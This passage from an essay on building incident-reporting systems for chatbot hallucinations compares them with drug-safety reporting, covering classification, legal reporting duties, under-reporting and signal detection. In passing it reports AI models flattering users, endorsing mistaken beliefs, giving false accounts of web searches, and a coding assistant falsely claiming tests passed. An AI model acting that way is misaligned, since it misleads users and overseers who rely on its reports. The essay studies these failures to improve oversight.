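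Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, has one of the more developed schemes for classifying unsupported claims, though it covers only court papers. Charlotin codes most cases by type of fault and type of material. For *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which lawyers had used ChatGPT for legal research, he recorded ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Because each fault has both codes, a reader can look up all the false quotations or all the problems with case law.

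Some entries fit the scheme badly. A Brazilian lawyer submitted a fable co-written with ChatGPT to an electoral court, and Charlotin coded it as a fabricated submission, although his summary mentions no invented authority. A few entries from 2023 have free-text descriptions, such as "Fictitious authorities", instead of codes. Software would treat each description as a separate category until someone recoded it.

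A coder also has to decide how many events a response contains, a problem that doesn't arise with a rash. GPT-5.3 Instant's algebra answer made at least two false claims, that the user's work was correct and that the equation had no solution, and withdrew the first before making the second. GPT-5.5 Instant also began by calling the work correct, but it then found the user's mistake and solved the equation. Both models failed if withdrawn claims count, but only GPT-5.3 Instant failed if they don't. It seems better to count only the claims that still stand at the end of the response, and to record withdrawn claims under a separate code because a hurried reader may stop at the opening "Yes".

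Context can also change the code. An invented court case is a failure in a legal brief but acceptable in a short story, and a coder who sees only the sentence can't tell which it is. Coding a model's claims also takes more expertise than coding drug reactions. A coder can take a patient's word for "my skin came up in red patches" but has to check whether a disputed statement about tax law has any support.

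### Seriousness and duplicates

Drug regulators call a reaction serious if it kills the patient, threatens their life, puts them in hospital or keeps them there, causes lasting disability or a birth defect, or is medically important in some other way. Severity is a separate measure, so a blinding headache that passes in an hour is severe but usually not serious. Gailmard and colleagues note that the FDA also sorts events by whether they were unexpected and whether the product caused them.

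The seriousness of a false sentence depends heavily on who reads it. The court in *Mata* fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 because the lawyers filed invented cases and then defended them. A student who used the same text in a practice essay might have lost a few marks. A form could grade the seriousness of both what happened and what would probably have happened if the reader had believed the claim. The second grade is a guess, and reviewers would disagree about it, but without it the system would treat every error that someone caught in time as trivial.

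A survey by ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, gives a rough idea of how much a system would lose by recording only actual harm. Of 124 respondents, mostly quality, safety or risk managers, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Only 9% reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The survey is small, and another 35% weren't sure whether they had seen such an output.

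Drug databases contain duplicates because a patient, a doctor and the manufacturer may all report the same case. Software looks for duplicates by comparing the age, sex, dates, drugs and reactions in pairs of reports, and gives more weight to unusual matches than to common ones. Two reports of a rare reaction in an 84-year-old man on the same day probably describe one case, unlike two reports of nausea in middle-aged women.

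That reasoning fails for sentences because many users of the same model version can receive the same unusual error, word for word, so an exact match doesn't show that two reports describe one event. Conversely, one screenshot that spreads on social media could produce hundreds of reports about a single conversation, each describing it differently. An identifier for the conversation would link those reports. A second identifier, shared by all reports of the same false claim, would let analysts count either separate events or separate faults without choosing between them in advance.

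Assigning the second identifier takes judgement. If a model gives one user the wrong year for a treaty and another user the wrong month, a reviewer could reasonably count these as one fault or two.

### Who runs the system

Dai and colleagues divide the possible operators into the developer of the AI system, an organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, and an outside body, such as a regulator or a charity. The choice affects what the operator can find out about a report and what it can do in response.

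The developer has the fullest information because it knows when it changed the system and can collect more data when a report raises a question. It can also fix the fault itself. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how Canvas Medical handled clinicians' reports about its product Hyperscribe, which turns recordings of medical visits into entries in the patient's chart. One clinician reported that when a patient described her father's psychiatric problems, Hyperscribe recorded them as hers, which is an unsupported claim. The company traced the fault to vague instructions about telling speakers apart. It rewrote the instructions and switched to a speech-to-text service that was better at recognising speakers, and complaints of this kind fell sharply.

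However, few of the reports concerned unsupported claims. Of the 107 pieces of feedback that Shah and colleagues analysed, only eight were about words attributed to the wrong speaker. Another 42 were about missing or inadequate chart entries, 22 were about matters such as the pause button, and 26 contained praise. Over three months, the share of feedback that reported errors fell from 79% to 30%. The drop is encouraging, but this share is not an error rate, because it would also fall if satisfied clinicians started writing in more often.

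A developer also decides what counts as a problem. Dai and colleagues warn that the developer may define the scope too narrowly or ignore the results.

A hospital or law firm that uses the product can't retrain the model, but it knows what its staff were trying to do and may have the corrected text. It can warn staff about a weakness, restrict the product's use or press the supplier for a fix, as in a hospital study of feedback on an AI scribe. But it sees only the errors that occur in its own work, so a hospital that finds one strange error can't tell whether 50 other hospitals have found it too.

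An outside body can compare products from different companies, but it has almost no information beyond the reports. It also can't fix the products itself, so it depends on publicity or the law to get them fixed. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, collected more information by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded what YouTube recommended to them. It found that the recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted watching, and that people who didn't speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded in public statements but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm.

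Legal powers don't guarantee that anyone will look for patterns in complaints. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to banks, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no further enforcement or legislation resulting from analysing those complaints together, and attribute this to the emphasis on resolving each one separately. Academic researchers have since found troubling patterns in the same data.

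A reporting system that combined the strengths of the developer and the outside body would probably work best. A user could send the outside body a conversation identifier, and the developer could be required to supply the model version and settings. The outside body would count the reports, and the developer would fix the model. No such system appears to exist for chatbots.

### What existing channels capture

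Buttons inside a product are the easiest way to report a failure. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on especially challenging conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged for factual errors. The result shows that flags can help a developer improve a model, but it probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI chose the conversations because earlier models had failed on them, so a new model that was no better overall but made different mistakes would also do better on them. The newer model also gives shorter answers, which give it fewer chances to make errors. For its August models, OpenAI reported errors as a share of all claims, which largely removes the effect of length.

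In both cases OpenAI used the flags as test material. It did not publish how many flags it received, which model versions they concerned or what types of error they described, so outsiders can't use them to look for new problems.

Anyone can read the public incident databases, but they mostly hold news events. The AI Incident Database accepts voluntary submissions about any AI system. Dai and colleagues cite one entry, which records that police in New Orleans used banned facial-recognition software. That entry is about a police department's decision, and even a thousand like it would reveal little about how often a particular system makes mistakes. The OECD's AI incident monitor, which gathers headlines automatically, has the same limitation.

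Health care has a channel closer to drug safety reporting. ECRI has taken free, confidential reports of faulty medical devices since 1972, and in August 2026 it explicitly opened its network to suspected AI errors. Doctors, nurses and health care organisations can report a wrong output even if they caught it before it reached a patient. The network would accept a report that a clinical chatbot invented a drug interaction, but not a report of an invented dissertation. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report. According to ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*, they contact the manufacturer if they find a specific hazard, tell the reporter their findings, add the case to ECRI's databases and sometimes publish an alert. On December 3, ECRI (2026) announced that it had also won an FDA contract to monitor how AI-enabled medical devices perform in practice.

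Court decisions are the best public source of unsupported claims, because opposing lawyers have a reason to check each other's references and judges write down what they find. Charlotin started his database of these decisions in April 2025, and it grew from 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026 to 2,334 by November 23 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

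The quarterly figures are falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and he thinks there are not that many cases "all things considered". He may be right about the models, but we can't tell from these figures, because lawyers may also have become more careful about checking references, and recent totals may rise as more decisions come to light. Nobody knows how many court papers lawyers prepare with AI, so there is no rate to compare. The database often lists the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified", so we can't use it to tell which models improved.

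The total also depends on the rule for including cases. Charlotin generally requires a court to have found, or at least implied, that someone relied on invented material. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts suspected as well as confirmed cases in the United Kingdom and reached 100 in October. A reader comparing the two trackers could easily mistake the effect of these rules for a difference between countries.

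Drug safety systems can themselves receive reports of harm from AI advice. *When generative AI goes off the rails* (Barus, de Canecaude and colleagues, 2026) covers adverse drug reactions that generative AI led to. It was written by pharmacologists, most of whom work at the regional centres that handle France's drug safety reports. These reactions can enter the system because the patient took a medicine and became ill, which satisfies the usual four elements. But the standard form was designed to identify the medicine, so the reporter would have to describe the chatbot's role in the free text. A doctor who didn't ask where the patient got the advice would file an ordinary drug report that didn't mention the chatbot.

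### What the law requires

Developers have to report some AI failures by law, and the deadlines resemble those for drugs. In the United States, for example, a drug manufacturer has 15 days to report a reaction that is both serious and unexpected. The AI laws in force or due to take effect as of December 2026 are:

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | December 2027 or August 2028, after a postponement |
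| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of the most capable models | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The EU's high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They did not postpone the rules for the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice for developers of those models sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, for reports due "without undue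 delay".

An ordinary unsupported claim would not have to be reported under any of these laws. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers events that lead "directly or indirectly" to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The word "indirectly" means that some false statements could be covered. If a model stated the wrong dose of a medicine and a patient nearly died after taking it, the developer might have to report the case, but it would not have to if a pharmacist noticed the mistake before the patient took the medicine.

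Whether a system counts as high-risk under the Act depends on its intended use. A research tool for judges is high-risk, while a similar tool for lawyers generally isn't. If both tools invented the same precedent, the duty to report serious incidents would generally cover only the judges' tool. Even then, someone would have to show that the false precedent had led to one of the listed harms, such as a breach of the right to a fair trial.

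California's law sets a higher threshold. Its critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries resulting from loss of control of a model or theft of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines by events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model's false account of its work might count under the law's clause on deceptive techniques, but only if it materially increased catastrophic risk. A coding assistant's false report that tests had passed would normally fall far short of that threshold. New York's law also concentrates on catastrophic risk.

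A California report would be of limited use for studying unsupported claims. The developer must give the date, explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, describe it briefly in plain words, and state whether it involved internal use of the model. The law does not specifically require a transcript or the exact model version. The state must also give members of the public a way to report critical safety incidents, which could later serve as a template for a wider system.

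### Compulsory reports for severe events, voluntary reports for the rest

Gailmard and colleagues think compulsory reporting should be narrow at first. Developers would have to report severe events, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by a model and security breaches. Developers, users and companies that build on the models could report less serious problems voluntarily. The design follows the FDA's, which requires reports from manufacturers and invites them from doctors and patients. The main argument for a narrow requirement is that broad criteria would produce so many inconsistent, low-priority reports that officials could miss reports of dangerous events. Companies facing a broad or vague duty might also comply only superficially.

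They would send reports to existing agencies where possible. Reports of AI failures in medical devices would go to the FDA, and reports of those in aircraft to the aviation reporting system. Lawmakers could widen the criteria as they learned more, as California did when it amended its data-breach law to cover biometric data. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief by three of the same researchers, argues that such a system could start without a new agency or massive new spending.

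Honesty failures are too common, and mostly too minor, for compulsory reporting. If a product gave 100 million responses a day, calculator hacking at GPT-5.4's rate would produce about 35,000 false accounts of web searches a day. The FDA's drug database received about 5,500 reports a day in 2025. Requiring a report for every case of this one failure in one product would therefore produce more than six times as many reports as that database receives, and hardly any of them would describe serious harm.

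A severity threshold avoids that flood but would also miss some failures that matter in large numbers, such as the flattery in the April 2025 version of GPT-4o. Most of the individual replies would have looked harmless, and the problem became clear only when many users compared theirs. Voluntary reporting could have collected those replies, but only if users recognised them as failures, a limitation that Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn about overloading agencies with minor reports, which could happen with voluntary reports too if enough people sent them.

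American drug manufacturers send the FDA individual reports of serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days. They cover most other reactions in periodic reports, quarterly for the first three years after approval and then yearly. A developer could similarly publish regular counts of unsupported claims by type and model version, and send individual reports only for severe cases and new kinds of failure. This would suit honesty failures better than a severity threshold alone, because it would also cover common, minor failures.

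A reporting system for AI models would need a rule about which failures count as unexpected. A drug reaction is unexpected if it is missing from the label, or is more severe or specific than the label indicates. The FDA approves the label. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is the system card, which the developer writes. A company could avoid filing individual reports by listing every conceivable failure in advance, unless someone outside the company had to approve the list.

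## Why most failures go unreported and which ones get through

A reporting system receives only the failures that somebody notices and takes the trouble to report. In drug safety, these are a small minority. Researchers estimate under-reporting, the share of failures that are never reported, by comparing official reports with a more thorough count. For example, they might search the records of every patient on a ward for several months, list the drug reactions they find, and check how many the staff reported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that made this kind of comparison and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%.

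The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. If 82% of reactions go unreported, each report stands for five or six reactions. At 94% it stands for about 17, and at 98% for 50. An analyst who multiplied every count by 17 could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the half of the estimates outside this range would make the error even larger.

Doctors don't reliably report serious reactions either. In five studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, it was 95% even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review, cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin blisters and peels. Canada had 674 episodes in six years, and its national programme received reports of 4%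 of them. Reporting evidently depends on the place as well as the reaction, since staff at one Australian centre had reported 71.6% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions.

Nobody appears to have made a comparable estimate for a chatbot. Doing so would require thoroughly counting the unsupported claims a model makes in real use, and counting how many of those claims users reported.

### The reasons doctors give

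In 1976 the drug safety pioneer W. H. W. Inman proposed a list of reasons why doctors don't report reactions, which became known as the "seven deadly sins". Other researchers have since added to it. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, looked for these reasons in 65 studies from 36 countries. The table lists nine of them, each with a guess at how a chatbot user might put it.

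| Reason | Share of studies that found it | Average share of respondents in those studies | Possible version for a chatbot user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of what to report, or how | 86% | 38% | "I didn't know I could report that" |
| Lethargy, including lack of time | 85% | 33% | "I'll just ask it again" |
| Complacency: only safe drugs reach the market | 46% | 29% | "They must have tested for this" |
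| Diffidence: fear of looking foolish | 45% | 27% | "Maybe I worded the question badly" |
| Insecurity: no way to be sure the drug did it | 34% | 34% | "Maybe the website was wrong" |
| No form to hand | 34% | 37% | "There's no button for this" |
| Fear of legal trouble | 29% | 20% | "I should have checked before I filed it" |
| Indifference: one case adds nothing | 28% | 24% | "Everyone knows chatbots make things up" |
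| No feedback on earlier reports | 9% | 29% | "Nothing happened last time" |

The two columns of percentages measure different things, and people often quote the first as if it were a share of doctors. Lack of feedback has a low percentage in the first column because only six studies found it. In those six, nearly three in ten respondents gave it as a reason, about as many as blamed complacency in the studies that found that. Lack of feedback may have appeared in so few studies because few researchers asked about it.

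García-Abeijon and colleagues found that these attitudes had changed little since their previous review in 2009. Age, sex and professional background made little difference to whether people reported.

Surveys like these are also limited because doctors can explain only why they didn't report reactions they recognised, not ones they missed. "Ignorance" covers some missed reactions, because it includes not knowing how to recognise them. For unsupported claims, most cases are probably missed.

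### Four steps from failure to report

Before an unsupported claim can become a report, a user has to notice that something is wrong, blame the model for it, think it worth reporting, and send the report. The chance of a report is the product of the chances at each step, where each applies only to failures that got through the steps before:

P(report) = P(noticed) × P(blamed on the model) × P(thought worth reporting) × P(sent)

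Suppose users notice 10% of a certain kind of failure. They blame the model for 80% of the failures they notice, think 25% of those are worth reporting, and send half of the reports they mean to send. That gives 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.01, or one report for every 100 failures.

With drugs, the hardest step is often working out what caused a symptom. A patient will almost certainly notice a rash, but it might come from the tablet, an infection or a new washing powder. A false sentence from a chatbot is easier to trace because it is on the screen, although a search tool or a bad document may share the blame. It is harder to notice that the sentence is false. People ask questions because they don't know the answers, so they are badly placed to spot a wrong one. A programmer who asks an assistant to run the tests hopes to avoid running them, and a user whose mistaken belief the model has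 just endorsed has little reason to doubt the reply. People are therefore less likely to report a falsehood when it is convincing, which is also when it can do more harm.

Even experts who are looking for errors don't find the same ones. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise checked what several models, including GPT-4o, had written about 20 published hospital cases. They could consult any medical reference. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that two people chose identical labels, the average agreement between pairs was 0.27 for the type of error and 0.35 for its clinical risk. When GPT-4o drew up a timeline of one patient's illness, one annotator objected that it left out a stomach operation, another that it ignored the timing of two clinic visits, and a third that it put some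 findings at the wrong point. Part of the disagreement was about how to classify errors, and the models are now old. But an ordinary user has no case file to compare with the answer and isn't looking for mistakes, so would presumably catch fewer.

A less common error can produce more reports if users notice it more often. Suppose that in one month a model invents 1,000 citations and makes 5,000 plausible errors about medicine doses. Users notice 10% of the invented citations, because a search for the title finds nothing, but only 1% of the dosage errors. If they report 10% of what they notice in both cases, there will be 10 reports of invented citations and 5 of dosage errors.

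| | Invented citations | Dosage errors |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Noticed | 100 | 50 |
| Reported | 10 | 5 |

The dosage errors are five times as common as the invented citations but are reported half as often. Users were equally willing to report either error once they noticed it, so the discrepancy arises entirely because they were ten times as likely to notice an invented citation as a dosage error.

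The share of failures that users notice can also change over time. If the next version of the model invents citations that are more believable, with real journals and plausible authors, users might notice 5% of them instead of 10%. Reports would fall by half even though the model invented just as many citations. A developer who tracked only the number of reports would conclude that the model had improved.

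The argument that noticing is the bottleneck rests more on reasoning than on data, because nobody seems to have measured all four steps for an AI model. Some evidence suggests that the later steps lose a lot of reports too. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models* also includes a late-2024 survey that asked 75 doctors, medical researchers and other professionals what they did about falsehoods from AI tools. Fifty-one checked other sources, 12 asked colleagues or experts, 11 ignored the error, 11 stopped using the tool and one told the model it was wrong. None of the listed responses was a report to the tool's developer, although the survey may not have offered that option. All these people had noticed a failure and dealt with it sensibly, but the developers may have learned nothing from them.

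### Five doctors and most of the feedback

AI scribes, which listen to medical visits and draft the notes, offer a better view of what happens after someone notices a failure. The doctor was in the room and usually reads the draft soon afterwards, so many errors should be easy to spot. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied feedback on Abridge's scribe that doctors in a large American hospital system sent through a form in the app. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used the scribe for 50,123 visits and left written comments on 467 of them, or 0.93%.

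Nobody knows how many of the notes contained errors, so that percentage is not a reporting rate. Some of the comments were praise or fragments such as "Hi", and the researchers removed 77 that had nothing to do with safety, which left 390. If one note in ten contained an error worth reporting, the doctors reported about 8% of those errors. If only one in 100 did, they reported nearly 80%. Only a check of the notes themselves, like other researchers' audit of three AI scribes, could show which rate is closer to the truth.

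Only 55 of the 470 doctors left any comments, and one of them wrote 151, almost a third of the total. When Dai and colleagues used software to group the safety-related comments by topic, 67 of them formed a group about sleep medicine, with complaints about missing symptoms and missing phone numbers for sleep centres. The researchers attribute this group to one sleep specialist who sent a great deal of feedback, though they don't say whether this was the doctor with 151 comments. The data don't show whether the scribe was especially bad at sleep medicine or this specialist was just more conscientious about reporting problems, but an analyst who saw only the groups might have concluded the first. A large group of reports about one problem can also hide other problems in statistical comparisons, an effect known as masking.

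To limit how much any one person could contribute, Dai and colleagues kept at most ten comments per doctor. The limit affected only five doctors but cut the safety-related comments from 390 to 101, so the published counts imply that those five had written nearly nine in ten of the original 390. The groups did not become clearer, and 13 comments about sleep disorders still formed a separate group. At least two doctors must have contributed to that group, since none could supply more than ten comments, which is weak evidence that the problem went beyond one specialist.

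The other 415 doctors didn't comment. Some may have had no complaints, while others may have corrected the draft and moved on to the next patient. The comments that did come in still revealed problems. The largest group, with 72 comments, was about misspelt drug names, wrong doses and unclear instructions for changing a dose. Doctors also reported diagnoses that the scribe had made up. A few diligent reporters can be enough to discover a failure, but their reports can't show how common it is or how it ranks against others.

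### News reports compared with a compulsory record

The public incident databases depend mostly on journalists, who are even more selective than users about what they report. For self-driving cars, researchers can check the databases against a nearly complete record, because California requires companies that test the cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year, and penalizes those that don't. Abraham and colleagues compared the state's collision reports with entries about self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

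The database never gained more than four such incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two counts also did not rise and fall together, so an analyst could not use the database even to follow the trend. The correlation between the monthly figures was 0.123, where 1 would mean that they moved in perfect step and 0 that they were unrelated. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one series that the other accounted for, about 1.5%. News coverage can lag behind events, so the researchers also tried shifting one series by up to six months. The highest correlation, at a shift of two months, was 0.199, too weak to rule out chance.

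They then used each series to assign every month to one of six phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level and trend of incidents. The two series gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. The researchers also found five months in the state's data when the level of incidents shifted abruptly, but only two of these shifts appeared in the database.

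The comparison has some flaws. The paper counts 85 months of overlap, but its dates cover 74, so the exact figures may need correcting. The database entries also seem to include some crashes outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, which would not appear in the state's records, so part of the mismatch comes from comparing different sets of cars. These problems could have lowered the correlation, but it probably wouldn't be strong without them.

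A news-based database is likely to be an even worse guide to false statements than to crashes. The people involved in a collision can hardly miss it, so nearly all the loss in the car data happens afterwards, when journalists decide which crashes to cover. Journalists select among unsupported claims too, but most of those claims are never noticed in the first place. The car finding is much less relevant to a report button inside a chatbot, since users can press it whether or not a journalist is interested. It also can't be repeated for text at present, because no company has to report every false statement its model makes, or how many responses the model gives.

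Abraham and colleagues still see a use for the database. Reading its entries one by one, they could pick out turning points, such as when the company Cruise arrived in California in 2022 and left after an accident in 2023. But they already knew the industry's history, so this is a fairly easy test.

### Publicity and the age of the product

News coverage can also change what people report. In drug safety, the "notoriety effect" is a rise in reports of a reaction after it has attracted attention, and the "ripple effect" is a rise in reports about similar drugs, as *Characterization of Antineoplastic Agents Inducing Taste and Smell Disorders* explains. A story about lawyers who relied on cases invented by one chatbot might similarly prompt other lawyers to check their own references, including those from rival chatbots, and reports would rise because more people were checking.

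Several studies have found that warnings about particular drugs led to more reports. In Italy, for example, this happened after three out of four official warnings. After a warning about the cholesterol drug cerivastatin, the FDA received many more reports of muscle breakdown in people taking drugs of the same class. But researchers may have chosen these examples because they were already famous. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) examined a broader set of 100 drugs that had been the subject of FDA alerts. For 43 of them, the researchers could also choose a "sham alert", a date 15 months before the real one when the FDA had announced nothing. They compared reports in the six months before and after each date. Reports rose by at least half after seven of the real alerts and after seven of the sham ones.

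Reports of the specific reaction named in an alert might be a better test, but real alerts did no better than sham ones on this measure. Over a full year, the median change was a 5% fall after real alerts and a 59% rise after sham ones.

This is reasonable evidence that the average alert does not cause a flood of reports. But the sham dates are a poor comparison in one respect, because they always came earlier in a drug's life, when its sales were more likely to be growing and reports would tend to rise anyway. A real alert may also lead doctors to prescribe the drug less. In that case, a steady number of reports would mean that the remaining patients and their doctors were reporting more. Four of the five researchers, including Hoffman, worked for AdverseEvents, a company that analysed the FDA's report data and so had an interest in the data being reliable. Most likely, ordinary alerts have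 little effect on reporting and a few widely publicised ones have a large effect.

AI failures probably have more of the second kind, because users can show each other what happened. Dai and colleagues, in their proposal for collecting individual reports, point out that ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 suited social media partly because it affected almost everyone. They contrast it with Reddit posts from around the same time about users who had developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. They speculate that reposts and likes on Twitter served as a rough count of people with the same complaint, while the Reddit threads and the magazine articles that followed told individual stories. A model's mistakes about the dates of obscure treaties would get little attention on either site.

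Publicity about the AI Incident Database's contents can also add to them. In early 2026 the database published a blog post about its contents that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* ran an article that referred to the post as a "study", according to Abraham and colleagues.

Reports may also depend on how long a product has been on sale. In the Weber effect, reports about a new drug peak around the end of its second year and then decline, even if the drug is no less dangerous. Doctors might pay close attention to a new drug and stop reporting its side effects once they are familiar. If so, comparing this year's reports about a new drug and an old one would make the new drug look worse than it is.

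The evidence for the Weber effect is mixed. Fierce Pharma's *Contrary to popular belief, side-effect reports on new meds keep a steady pace* describes a study of 62 drugs launched between 2006 and 2010, in which reports rose at first but did not follow the expected pattern. According to *Little evidence of Weber effect in US FAERS* (2014), Hoffman was also the lead author of that study, so the two broad findings against reporting biases in the FDA's database are not entirely independent. More recently, *Diverging Safety Signals* examined European reports on three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Only one of them, nusinersen, had a peak in reports at the end of its second year.

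No one seems to have tested for a Weber effect in AI models, and a two-year peak is hardly possible when developers replace models within months. A shorter burst of reports is plausible, though, in the first days after a release, as enthusiasts try to break the new model. Comparing versions by reports per million responses in their first 30 days would remove most of the bias, if the releases attracted similar attention.

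### Getting more reports, and more representative ones

Measures that increase reporting do not necessarily make the reports more representative. In the citation and dosage example, suppose that a better form doubles the share of noticed failures that users report, from 10% to 20%. The monthly totals rise to 20 reports of invented citations and 10 of dosage errors. Invented citations still look twice as common as dosage errors, even though they are rarer.

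Helping users notice failures can make the proportions in the reports more or less accurate. A tool that automatically looked up every citation might raise the share of invented citations that users notice from 10% to 40%. If users again reported 10% of the failures they noticed, they would send 40 reports of invented citations and five of dosage errors, which is further from the true ratio than before. If the model's answers instead linked each dose to the official prescribing information, so that users noticed 10% of dosage errors, they would send 50 reports of dosage errors and ten of invented citations, which matches the true ratio of five to one. Monitors therefore need to know which checking tools users had, and when they got them, to interpret a change in the reports.

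Many doctors say they have no time to report or no form to hand. Putting the form where they work is the simplest remedy, but the scribe study suggests that this is not enough, because its form was already inside the app. When a doctor deletes a sentence from a draft note, the app could ask whether the sentence was wrong and accept a single tap as the answer. But frequent questions would annoy people, who might learn to dismiss them without reading. The deletion is a clue even if the app doesn't ask, and Dai and colleagues include the scribe's edit history among the information that a report could contain. Doctors also delete sentences that are true but clumsy, so someone would have to separate factual corrections from stylistic ones. A chatbot's developer could likewise search conversations for users who tell the model that it is wrong, as one respondent in the medical survey did.

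Training has had more disappointing results. García-Abeijon and colleagues found that workshops and lectures lead health workers to report more, but that the gains fade, so they recommend repeating the sessions. They also suggest nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented), which have improved other habits of health workers, but they cite no trial of nudges for drug reporting. Training would be even harder to arrange for chatbot users, most of whom have no employer or professional body to organise it.

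Telling people what happened to their reports takes little effort and is probably worthwhile. The surveys show that some doctors stop reporting because they hear nothing back, but they don't show how many more reports a reply would produce. A drug company can seldom tell a patient that it has removed a side effect, but an AI developer could write to everyone who reported a particular fault and say which version fixed it. The message would have to be accurate to avoid making another unsupported claim.

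Legal protection matters most to people whose report reveals their own mistake. A lawyer who reports an invented case after filing it admits to not checking it. Of the 11 American reporting systems that Gailmard and colleagues list, the one for aviation safety offers the most protection. It protects pilots and others who report a problem from civil liability and from the aviation regulator's penalties, including suspension of their flying certificates. The FDA's drug reporting system protects health workers from civil liability when they report voluntarily. The AI Incident Database has no formal protections. Abraham and colleagues suggest giving companies liability protection or regulatory credit for disclosing near misses.

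Gailmard and colleagues note that voluntary systems can suffer from under-reporting even with liability protection. In the studies that found legal fears, an average of about 20% of respondents named them. Ordinary chatbot users have less to fear from the law than from exposing a private conversation, so letting them remove personal details before sending a transcript would probably help them more than liability protection.

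A legal duty to report worked well for self-driving cars because a collision is obvious, easy to define and hard for a company to deny. Unsupported claims have none of these advantages. No law can make users report a falsehood that they believe, and a developer can pass on only what it knows. But the law could require developers to publish how many complaints they receive about each model version, which would at least let outsiders see what users had noticed. Abraham and colleagues would extend the EU's duty to report serious incidents to incidents of every type, with deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days depending on severity. They want clear triggers, such as "any unwanted harm to legal rights". That example would exclude most honesty failures, and a trigger wide enough to include them would produce the large volume of reports that led Gailmard and colleagues to prefer a narrow duty.

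New reporting duties also make it harder to compare reports from before and after they take effect. A European law that came into force in 2012, with a transition period until November 2017, changed which non-serious reactions drug companies had to report to EudraVigilance, the European database. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* attributes much of the database's growth to non-serious reports from patients and other members of the public after the change. German reports on drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder rose between 2017 and 2018, probably because of the new rules, according to *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions*. Someone looking only at the totals could have concluded that the drugs had become more dangerous.

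## Finding signals by comparing report counts

Suppose a reporting system has received 40 reports of invented citations from one model version. If nobody knows how many responses that version produced or how many failures went unreported, the 40 reports might come from 50 failures in a million responses or 10,000 in a billion.

Researchers can sometimes find a rough substitute for missing exposure data. In a case study of deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues estimated use from the stars (bookmarks) GitHub users had given eight major open-source projects, halving each star's weight every 24 months. Such an estimate may track the spread of a technology, but it can't show which of two chatbots answered more requests for references.

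Disproportionality analysis does without exposure by comparing the mix of reports about different models. To see why this works, break the number of reports into three factors:

reports = *E* × *p* × *r*

Here *E* is the exposure, *p* is the share of those responses in which the failure occurred, and *r* is the share of failures that users reported. Take two models, A and B, and divide each one's reports of invented citations by its reports of all other failures. If both kinds of failure could have occurred in the same responses, *E* appears in the top and bottom of each fraction and cancels. Dividing A's fraction by B's then removes *r*, provided that both models' users favour invented citations over other failures to the same degree. A's users could report 10% of everything and B's users 1% without affecting the result, which is:

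(*p* for A's invented citations ÷ *p* for A's other failures) ÷ (*p* for B's invented citations ÷ *p* for B's other failures)

This method compares the mix of failures in model A with the mix in model B. It doesn't show how often either model fails. The two conditions, on exposure and on reporting, often don't hold, and many of its mistakes come from that.

### The two-by-two table

An analyst starts by sorting every report in the database into four cells. The figures here are made up:

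| | Invented citations | Other failures | Total |
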